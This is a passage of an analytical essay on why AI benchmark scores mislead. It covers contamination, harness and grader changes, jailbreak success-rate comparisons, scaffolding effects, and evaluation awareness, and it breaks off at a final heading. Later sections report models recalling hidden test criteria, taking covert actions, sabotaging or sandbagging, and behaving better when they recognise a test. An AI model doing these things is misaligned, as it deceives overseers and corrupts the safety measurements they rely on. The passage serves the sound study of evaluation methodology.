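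The study also compares models at equal training compute, so its results are consistent with models having improved by using more of it. The comparison also leaves out gains in efficiency after training. For example, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B at similar training compute, but it has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

A sudden jump in ability as models grow may also depend on practice. Without task training, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twentieth as much. (Scoring rules can also create apparent jumps, but here the rule stayed the same.)

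### Equal training without a training set

Many benchmarks lack suitable practice material, and the choice of material affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave one small maths model 1,000 practice examples from each of four sources in turn. Its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

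Their alternative has two stages, both of which use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times without the answer key, and the training rewards whichever answer is most common. If 14 of the 32 answers are correct and the rest are scattered among different errors, the model learns to give the correct answer more often, but if the most common answer is wrong, it learns that error instead.

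Although the second stage trains models on the test questions, it doesn't give them the answers. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the maths problems and tested them on the other half, where the models did almost as well. Scores varied by less than one point across three choices of the single example.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In the published scores, these versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had received the extra practice, the lead almost vanished. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and stayed ahead. This shows that the correction does not simply make all models equal.

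Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Their evidence is strongest where the base model fails almost completely. A small Llama model's score on the maths problems rose from 0.6% to 40.5% after practice that used one example and the majority votes among its own answers. This practice could hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so it must have had most of the ability already.

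However, the reinforcement learning that they give to the base model resembles the training whose benefit they want to measure. If a drug trial gave the drug to the control group as well, the difference would vanish even if the drug worked. The result therefore suggests that a simple procedure can match the more elaborate ones, but it doesn't show that those procedures achieved nothing. The starting gap also relies on scores from earlier papers, which may have tested the models under different conditions. In the Llama comparison, the further-trained version fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3% after the practice, which may reflect such a difference.

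The method works only when the most common answer is a reasonable guide to the correct one. On a medical benchmark, a model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. Wang and Heckel say majority voting is unsuitable for writing code, because correct programs can look quite different, and they have not tested the method on tasks that require a series of actions. Much current interest in AI concerns these two areas.

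### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a separate problem. A model that has practised thousands of similar problems may be able to solve a new one, while a model that has memorized the answers to a test may not. (Temporal leakage in forecasting tests is a related case.)

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four open base models for contamination from 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model will usually invent more questions in the same style, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitalization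 and spacing.

By this standard, the leakage rates for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base were 96.3% on HumanEval (programming problems), 80.1% on GSM8K and 85.4% on OpenBookQA (science questions). The model also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base on the same benchmarks were 9.1%, 0.8% and 0%.

Exact copies are strong evidence, but the researchers point out one exception. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including the two that leaked little else.

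Finding no copies proves much less than finding some, because a model may have learned from a test without reciting it, or may have seen the questions in paraphrase or translation. The strict matching rule also misses some obvious cases. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has stricter tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE had evidently memorized nearly all the problems, yet its leakage rate on HumanEval+ was only 6.1%. The procedure is also harder to use on chatbots, because it requires a model that keeps writing after its answer, and chatbots normally stop.

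Qin and colleagues also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, in which an AI agent completes tasks using a computer's command line and hidden tests check the result. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. An automatic judge found apparent recall of this kind on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the models worked on the tasks without such a prompt, the figures were 9 of 63 for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3.

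Some of these cases may be good guesses, since vocal ranges are standard musical knowledge, and the judge can make mistakes. A better test is to change the task so that the remembered rule is wrong. Qin and colleagues cite an audit that did this (Schaeffer and Räuker, 2026). Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, whereas a good guesser would have followed the new instructions.

### How much did the leaked answers help?

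Finding leaked questions doesn't reveal how much they raised the score, because the model might have answered many of them correctly anyway:

inflation = share leaked × (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy on them if unseen)

Qin and colleagues avoid the unknown last term by marking every leaked item wrong. This lowers ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average falls by only 1.5 points.

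That penalty is harsh, and the researchers' own figures suggest a much smaller effect. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions were unmatched, so it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the matched ones. If the unmatched questions were equally hard and truly unseen, leakage raised the score by about 5 points, not 74. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives an increase of about one point.

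The smaller figures are probably too low, because a model that reproduces 80% of a test in order may well have been trained on the rest. The true inflation for the detected items could be anywhere between the results of the two calculations. ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but the adjusted ranking does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models. Testing the models on new questions of the same difficulty would give better evidence than either calculation.

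### Choosing a correction

The three main corrections address different causes, and each can remove something that it should leave alone.

| Correction | What it removes | What it may wrongly remove | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for capability | Gains expected of any more capable model | Safety gains that a method achieves by raising capability | Leaked safety-test answers |
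| Equal task training | Differences in practice with the task | Real skill that the developer taught through similar practice | Leaked answers |
| Fresh or private items | Memory of particular questions and answers | Real ability, if the new items are harder | Practice with the format |

Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than an older one on a multiple-choice safety test. General capability contributes 8 points, practice with the format 5, leaked answers 3 and a new safety method 4. If these effects add up, using fresh questions reduces the gain to 17 points, then giving both models the same task training reduces it to 12, and then adjusting for capability leaves the 4 points due to the method. An analyst who made only one of these corrections would still credit the method with at least 12 points.

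In practice, the effects of general capability and test familiarity overlap. If the capability score comes from multiple-choice tests, adjusting for it will also remove some of the gain from practice with the format. Subtracting the full effect of practice as well would remove that part of the gain twice. It is safer to give the models equal task training first and measure both their capability and safety afterwards.

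Fresh items seem the least likely to do harm, but they must be as hard as the old ones. MaxxBench makes small changes to familiar programming tasks. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. They interpret these drops as a sign of overfitting to the original tasks. The changed tasks may also be harder, as the new photographs in the ImageNet replication were, and the similar drops in the two models are consistent with that. Testing a model that had certainly never seen the originals would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

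Restricting access to a test protects against familiarity less than it might seem to. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, restricts access to its items, and the makers of a leaderboard chose it partly for that reason. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had an advantage on GPQA, which almost disappeared after the models received equal task training. By 2026, ERNIE could recite 34.6% of the questions in GPQA's main set.

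In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for *saturation*, the point at which a test can no longer reliably separate the best models. They found no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones, but four is too few to conclude that secrecy has no effect. Saturation is also an indirect measure of contamination, since a private test will saturate too if models master the task. Still, Akhtar and colleagues plausibly argue that secrecy may not be a lasting defence, because developers can adapt to the format and subject matter of a well-known test without seeing its questions.

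The right correction also depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital that will use a model as supplied should test it on fresh cases without equalizing the candidates' training first, because the model's familiarity with such cases will also help the staff. A hospital that plans to train the model on its own records before using it should compare the candidates after equal training. In Wang and Heckel's medical test, the score of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86% after extra training.

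## Changes in tasks, graders and test software

Testers sometimes revise their tasks, test software and graders, and a revision between two measurements can make an unchanged model look better or worse. This measurement artefact can be larger than the difference between two generations of models.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

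The harnesses differed in what information the model could carry forward. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed for the model.

The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting, so a reader can compare them at equal effort:

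| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness effect therefore has no single size. Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher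 scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this result. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two settings, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had published the same comparison, and that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra's lead shrinks from 92 points to 55. That is still a very large improvement, so TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect.

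A shared harness can be unfair if it discards a model's earlier reasoning, because a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more than a model trained to take notes. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own settings. A comparison between developers needs either the shared harness or the best available harness for each model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

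Much smaller differences in software can also change results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2024 exercise in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same maths benchmark on the same model and got different results. According to the post, the institutes traced the discrepancy to the code that extracted answers and to limits on output length.

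### Repaired benchmarks

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says it addressed errors in 42% of problems. The website systems-analysis.ru counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350.

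Suppose 100 of a test's 350 problems have a wrong official answer, so correct solutions to them are marked wrong. An old model that can solve half of all the problems gets credit for 125 of the other 250, or 36% of the test. A new model that can solve 60% would score 43%. After the organisers fix every answer, the two models score 50% and 60%. Comparing the old model's original score with the new model's corrected score gives a gain of 24 points, although the real gain is 10. If both models were scored on the faulty test, the gain would appear to be only 7 points.

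Faults that affect all models alike change the level of the scores more than the ranking. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI reported that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

Arithmetic can sometimes limit how much of a score increase could come from changes to the test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of the new version. The 2025 leader had solved two or three problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, and even if the 2025 leader would have solved all 12 after correction, it would have scored at most 15 out of 43, or 35%. The corrections therefore cannot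 explain most of the rise.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation and rejected other correct programs.

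OpenAI chose which problems to audit based on a model's failures, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500, though the true share could be higher if some unaudited problems are also faulty. If all 82 were impossible, a model could legitimately score at most 84%. The leading models in early 2026 scored 79.2%, so they may have had little room left for real progress.

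OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

### Time horizons before and after a revision

METR has changed both the tasks and the statistics behind its time horizons. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised set of tasks, and the estimate for the same model rose to 60 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected the statistical model that turns test results into a horizon, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At the doubling time of 89 days that METR estimated in January, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

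Such changes distort a trend if the older points are not updated. Suppose a revision raises every model's horizon by a third. An old model had a horizon of 60 minutes before the revision, and a model released six months later has a horizon of 160 minutes after it. The chart shows a doubling time of 4.2 months. The old model would have had a horizon of 80 minutes on the revised tasks, so the true doubling time is six months.

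Revisions rarely affect all models in the same proportion, so rerunning one old model is usually not enough to repair the chart. The March correction affected recent models most, so it altered the slope of the trend as well as its level. An analyst therefore needs to run several old models, both weak and strong, on the new version. METR's January table includes models going back to GPT-4 from 2023. A change in the statistics is easier to handle than a change in the tasks, because METR can recalculate old results without rerunning any models.

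### Scoring rules and sudden jumps

A scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a leap. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. The chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of ten correct steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
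| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving success per step from 50% to 80% barely shows in the success rate for the whole task, while improving it from 90% to 95% nearly doubles that rate. The same applies to safeguards. If a filter lowers an attacker's success from 95% to 90% on each of ten steps, an evaluator could truthfully report either a 5-point drop in success per step or a 42% drop in completed attacks.

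Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric. Other researchers had reported that certain abilities, such as arithmetic with long numbers, were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. The usual score gave credit only if the entire answer was correct. When Schaeffer and his colleagues measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

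The argument was a useful correction, but it doesn't explain away every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that, even with smoother metrics, models stayed at chance on some tasks until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold. Practice with the test format can also change the point at which models start to beat chance. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program with nine correct steps and one fatal error may be useless. The multiplication is also only a rough guide for current models, which can notice an error and go back.

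### When attack success rates can be compared

Safety researchers often compare attack success rates to show that one system is safer than another or that one attack method is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and they must measure those quantities accurately (*measurement validity*). A medical trial that compared two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

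Their main example of this failure is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. Huang and colleagues sampled one response per harmful request for the rival attack and 392 for their own, eight at each of 49 settings. They counted their attack as successful if the highest-scoring response broke the rules. If each response independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time, so the comparison cannot show which attack is better.

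How much a success rate rises when testers pool attempts depends on how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt, while another always complies with one request in ten and never with the rest. Both have a success rate of 10% with one attempt per request. With 50 attempts, the first system's rate rises to 99.5%, while the second's stays at 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's responses more random. Up to fairly high temperatures, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20%, but the risk spread across more requests and the pooled rate rose.

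In one study, researchers repeated each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once against a small Llama 2 model. In another, the best of 17 published attacks on the same model reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but an elaborate attack should at least have to beat simple repetition with the same number of tries.

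Measurement can fail because of the requests themselves. One published set of "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, which few people would call a violation of any company's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A system that answers the others will have a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

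It can also fail because of the grader. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts,

expected recorded rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

In their example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the recorded success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failed attacks as successes. A comparison can therefore be biased even when the same grader is used for both systems and is equally accurate overall on each.

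Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may also confuse a model and make it give rambling answers, which graders wrongly count as successful attacks.

False alarms accumulate when testers pool attempts. With a false alarm rate of 1% and 50 independent attempts per request, a perfectly safe system would have a recorded success rate of 39%.

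### Agent scaffolds and answer formats

Developers often run a model inside an agent scaffold, software that lets it work in several steps, use tools or divide a task into parts. Most safety benchmarks test the model without one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether benchmark scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The study covered six models, four safety benchmarks and four set-ups, with 60,112 scored responses.

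When asked directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, averaged over the benchmarks. Adding a loop with simple tools lowered this rate to 75.1%, and adding a second copy of the model as a critic lowered it to 75.0%. The fourth set-up, *map-reduce*, divides each question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the results. This lowered the rate by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

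Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it divided a question. Only the last step received the full question again. Gringras therefore suspected that the question format caused much of the loss. The LessWrong post, an earlier account of the same study, made the stronger claim that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding".

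In the best test of this explanation, Gringras put the options back into map-reduce and ran it on 200 questions with five models. Together, the models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored, so restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to zero for Llama 4. The new version also told the models to consider the options, so the instructions changed as well as the format, and the test covered only two of the benchmarks. Format probably explains a good part of the loss, but Gringras rightly says that his comparisons cannot separate it from effects on reasoning.

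Another experiment in the study gave the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. Safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on a test of sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% on the bias benchmark BBQ when the models had to answer in their own words. On MMLU, which measures knowledge, scores fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. These differences are easy to overread, because the grader changed together with the format. Software extracted the letter from the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge marked the open ones. The experiment also gave every step the full question, so it does not reproduce what map-reduce did. (The earlier account had put the multiple-choice score on BBQ at 83.0%, which made the gap look more than three times as large.)

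The loss of 7.3 points applies to anyone who gives this kind of scaffold multiple-choice questions, but few users do, and an ordinary request has no answer options to lose. Averaging also cancels out opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, but the average over five models changed by only 0.4.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study. When he left that model out, the loss from map-reduce remained, at 5.6 points.

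### Separating the model from the test

A *bridging run* runs the same model on the old and new versions of a test. Suppose an old model scored 40% on the old version and a new model scores 65% on the revised one. If the old model scores 50% on the revised version, 10 of the 25 points come from the revision and 15 from the difference between the models. Running the new model on the old version is also useful. If it scores 52% there, its lead is 12 points on the old version and 15 on the revised one, and the analyst should report both. Epoch AI did part of this by computing scores on the corrected FrontierMath for a selection of earlier models. Once a developer withdraws a model, bridging becomes impossible and the chart should show a break.

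When several components change, a crossed design can separate their effects. OpenAI could have run Sol with neither setting, with each one alone and with both. Changing one component at a time from a fixed starting point takes fewer runs, but it can miss effects that appear only when components are combined. In ARC Prize's results, an analyst who varied effort only in the Provider Adapter harness would have concluded that effort hardly matters. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from four decades of research on language software and lists entangled design choices among the recurring faults.

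If only the grader has changed, evaluators can regrade stored outputs instead of running the models again. *Blinded regrading* removes anything that identifies which outputs came from the old or new model, mixes them and gives them all to the same grader. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold before an AI judge saw the responses, but the choice of grader still mattered. A keyword search, a common way to detect refusals, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it put the rate at which intermediate steps leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% for the judge. Regrading is possible only if the outputs were kept, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that published studies seldom provide enough detail for it.

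A common grader can still make different errors on different systems. If people check a random sample of outputs from each system, the analyst can estimate TPR and FPR separately for each and turn the earlier formula around:

*α* = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems with recorded rates of 46% and 60%, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which are both 50%.

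The correction can also reveal a larger effect. Suppose a safeguard reduces true attack success from 10% to 2%, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% in both periods. The recorded rate falls from 13.5% to 6.7%, so the safeguard seems to halve successful attacks when it prevents four in five. False positives account for 4.9 percentage points of the 6.7% recorded with the safeguard in place.

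At such low rates, the corrected figure is very sensitive to the estimate of FPR. If the estimate had been 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate after the safeguard would have been 0.8% instead of 2%, and an estimate of 7% would have made it negative. The division also multiplies chance errors by 1.2 for this grader, and would multiply them by 5 for one with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. When successes are rare, it is often better to have people check every output the grader flags and a random sample of those it doesn't flag.

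## Safety training and models that recognise tests

A model's measured rate of misconduct can fall even if the tasks, grader and test software stay the same. Many language models can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model states it, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so safety training that makes them better at recognising tests will improve their scores even if they treat real users no better.

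The problem already affects safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

### How recognition lowers the measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it does not. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of misconduct is

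20% × 2% + 80% × 20% = 16.4%

Safety training then raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else. The measured rate becomes

60% × 2% + 40% × 20% = 9.2%

The training appears to have cut misconduct by 44%. But if the model rarely mistakes ordinary use for a test, it still misbehaves with real users about 20% of the time. In general,

false reduction = increase in recognition × (rate when unrecognised − rate when recognised)

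which here is 0.4 × 18, or 7.2 percentage points. There is no false reduction if the model behaves the same way in both situations, or if training leaves recognition unchanged.

Changes in recognition can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the trained model's measured misconduct rate is 9.2%. Its developer then makes the tests more realistic, so that the model again recognises only 20% of them, and further training cuts misconduct in unrecognised tests from 20% to 11%. The measured rate is still 20% × 2% + 80% × 11% = 9.2%, although misconduct in use has almost halved.

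### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe a joint attempt to train models not to scheme. A model schemes when it pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo Research tests models for such behaviour. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

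Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to alert people when it cannot satisfy all the rules. The training used a narrow set of situations in which the model had a reason to break rules in secret. According to The Decoder, the data also included examples meant to stop the models from refusing ordinary requests.

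The researchers then ran the models through 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which tested for types of misconduct that the training had not covered, such as sabotage and deliberately poor performance.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Stated awareness of being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

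After safety training, covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but the models also mentioned being tested more often. That increase can happen without safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, stated awareness of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A comparison of early and late versions of a model can therefore include a false safety gain even if nobody tried to make the model safer.

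To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding it made them less common. This is stronger evidence than comparing runs in which the model did and did not mention a test, because those runs may also differ in other ways. For example, an especially tempting scenario might also be easier to recognise as a test.

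Results for other models are mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios when Anthropic suppressed its stated awareness of being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing statements of such awareness had at most small effects. The size of the error probably varies a good deal between models.

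### How much of the fall recognition explains

OpenAI's and Apollo Research's summaries give the direction of awareness's effect, but not how much of the fall in covert actions it explains. If the published rates all average over the same tests, they do set an upper limit on how much *stated* awareness could explain. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have taken a covert action in all of them, this would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert action rate fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points.

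The likely contribution is far smaller. If the models never took covert actions when they mentioned a test, and these mentions were spread evenly over the tests, the increase in mentions would have lowered the rate of covert actions by about 0.3 percentage points for o3 and 0.4 for o4-mini. These estimates are generous, since Apollo Research reports that models sometimes misbehave after correctly guessing the purpose of a test.

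Models may also recognise tests without saying so in their reasoning, which could explain more of the improvement. For this to explain the whole fall in o3, the share of unrecognised tests would have had to shrink by a factor of about 32, for example from 80% to 2.5%. That would be a drastic change, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the researchers can't rule out such a change, because they measured awareness by reading the models' reasoning.

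Another OpenAI test used conversations representative of real use, in which a model might claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. Anti-scheming training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions. OpenAI says test awareness may be one reason for the smaller improvement, but warns that the two tests use different methods. They also measure different misconduct, so the gap between 97% and 55% is not an estimate of the share due to awareness. However, these conversations contain fewer obvious signs of a test, so the improvement on them is the best evidence that training has a substantial effect apart from test awareness.

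The effect also largely lasted through further capability training, after which o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. However, capability training can increase models' awareness of being tested, which may also have kept this figure low. Apollo Research concludes that awareness appears to have driven part of the reduction and that the method as studied is not sufficient for future models.

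A fuller experiment could measure misconduct with and without test awareness, both before and after training. Even then, the share of the change due to recognition would depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose training raises recognition from 20% to 60%, as in the first example, and also halves the misconduct rates, from 2% to 1% in recognised tests and from 20% to 10% in unrecognised tests. The measured rate falls from 16.4% to 4.6%, a drop of 11.8 points. If the analyst changes recognition first and behaviour second, recognition accounts for 7.2 points, or 61% of the drop. In the opposite order, it accounts for 3.6 points, or 31%. The rate in unrecognised tests, which fell from 20% to 10%, is a better figure to report.

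### Why sorting transcripts does not help

If every run in which the model mentions a test is discarded, the remaining runs can still include some in which it recognised one, because a transcript shows what the model said and did but not everything it recognised. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate things.

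Suppose the model in the first example initially mentions every test it recognises. Training raises recognition from 20% to 60%, but the model now mentions only a quarter of the tests it recognises, or 15% of all tests. Before training, the remaining runs are all unrecognised tests, with a misconduct rate of 20%. After training, 85 of every 100 runs remain, of which 45 are silently recognised and 40 unrecognised. Their misconduct rate is

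(45 × 2% + 40 × 20%) / 85 = 10.5%

Sorting has produced an apparent reduction of nearly half, although the model behaves as it did before in each kind of test. The analyst would also see stated awareness fall from 20% to 15% and might conclude that the tests had become more convincing.

Something similar may have happened between two versions of Claude. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by AISI, which asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged by spontaneous mentions alone, awareness would seem to have dropped by about four fifths. The higher figures may be inflated, however, because the question could prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while working.

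Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models, comparing whether they mentioned being tested with signals in their internal activity. In every model, some of this activity distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations better than chance. But this signal was a poor predictor of which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. Its correlation with such mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no stronger than a randomly chosen signal's.

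In Olmo3-32B, training also raised the share of answers with any hint of stated awareness, from 3.4% after the first stage of training on example answers to 6.1% after the final reasoning stage. The internal signal distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations about equally well after both stages, but these prompts also differ in topic and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

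Internal signals are no easy replacement for transcripts. Donnelly and colleagues built a research model that adds a marker to its answer when it treats a prompt as a test, then checked whether three kinds of internal measurement could predict the marker. The best version of each had a median AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 (0.5 is chance) across four sets of prompts. The marker is also imperfect, since it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, but only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The measurements may therefore be better than these scores suggest, but they are not reliable enough to sort runs.

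Even if a model mentioned every test it recognised, keeping only the runs without such a mention would still be post-treatment selection, because training changes which runs remain. For example, if the trained model recognises all the obvious traps, only the subtle ones are left, and these may be less likely to elicit misbehaviour.

### What an average score leaves open

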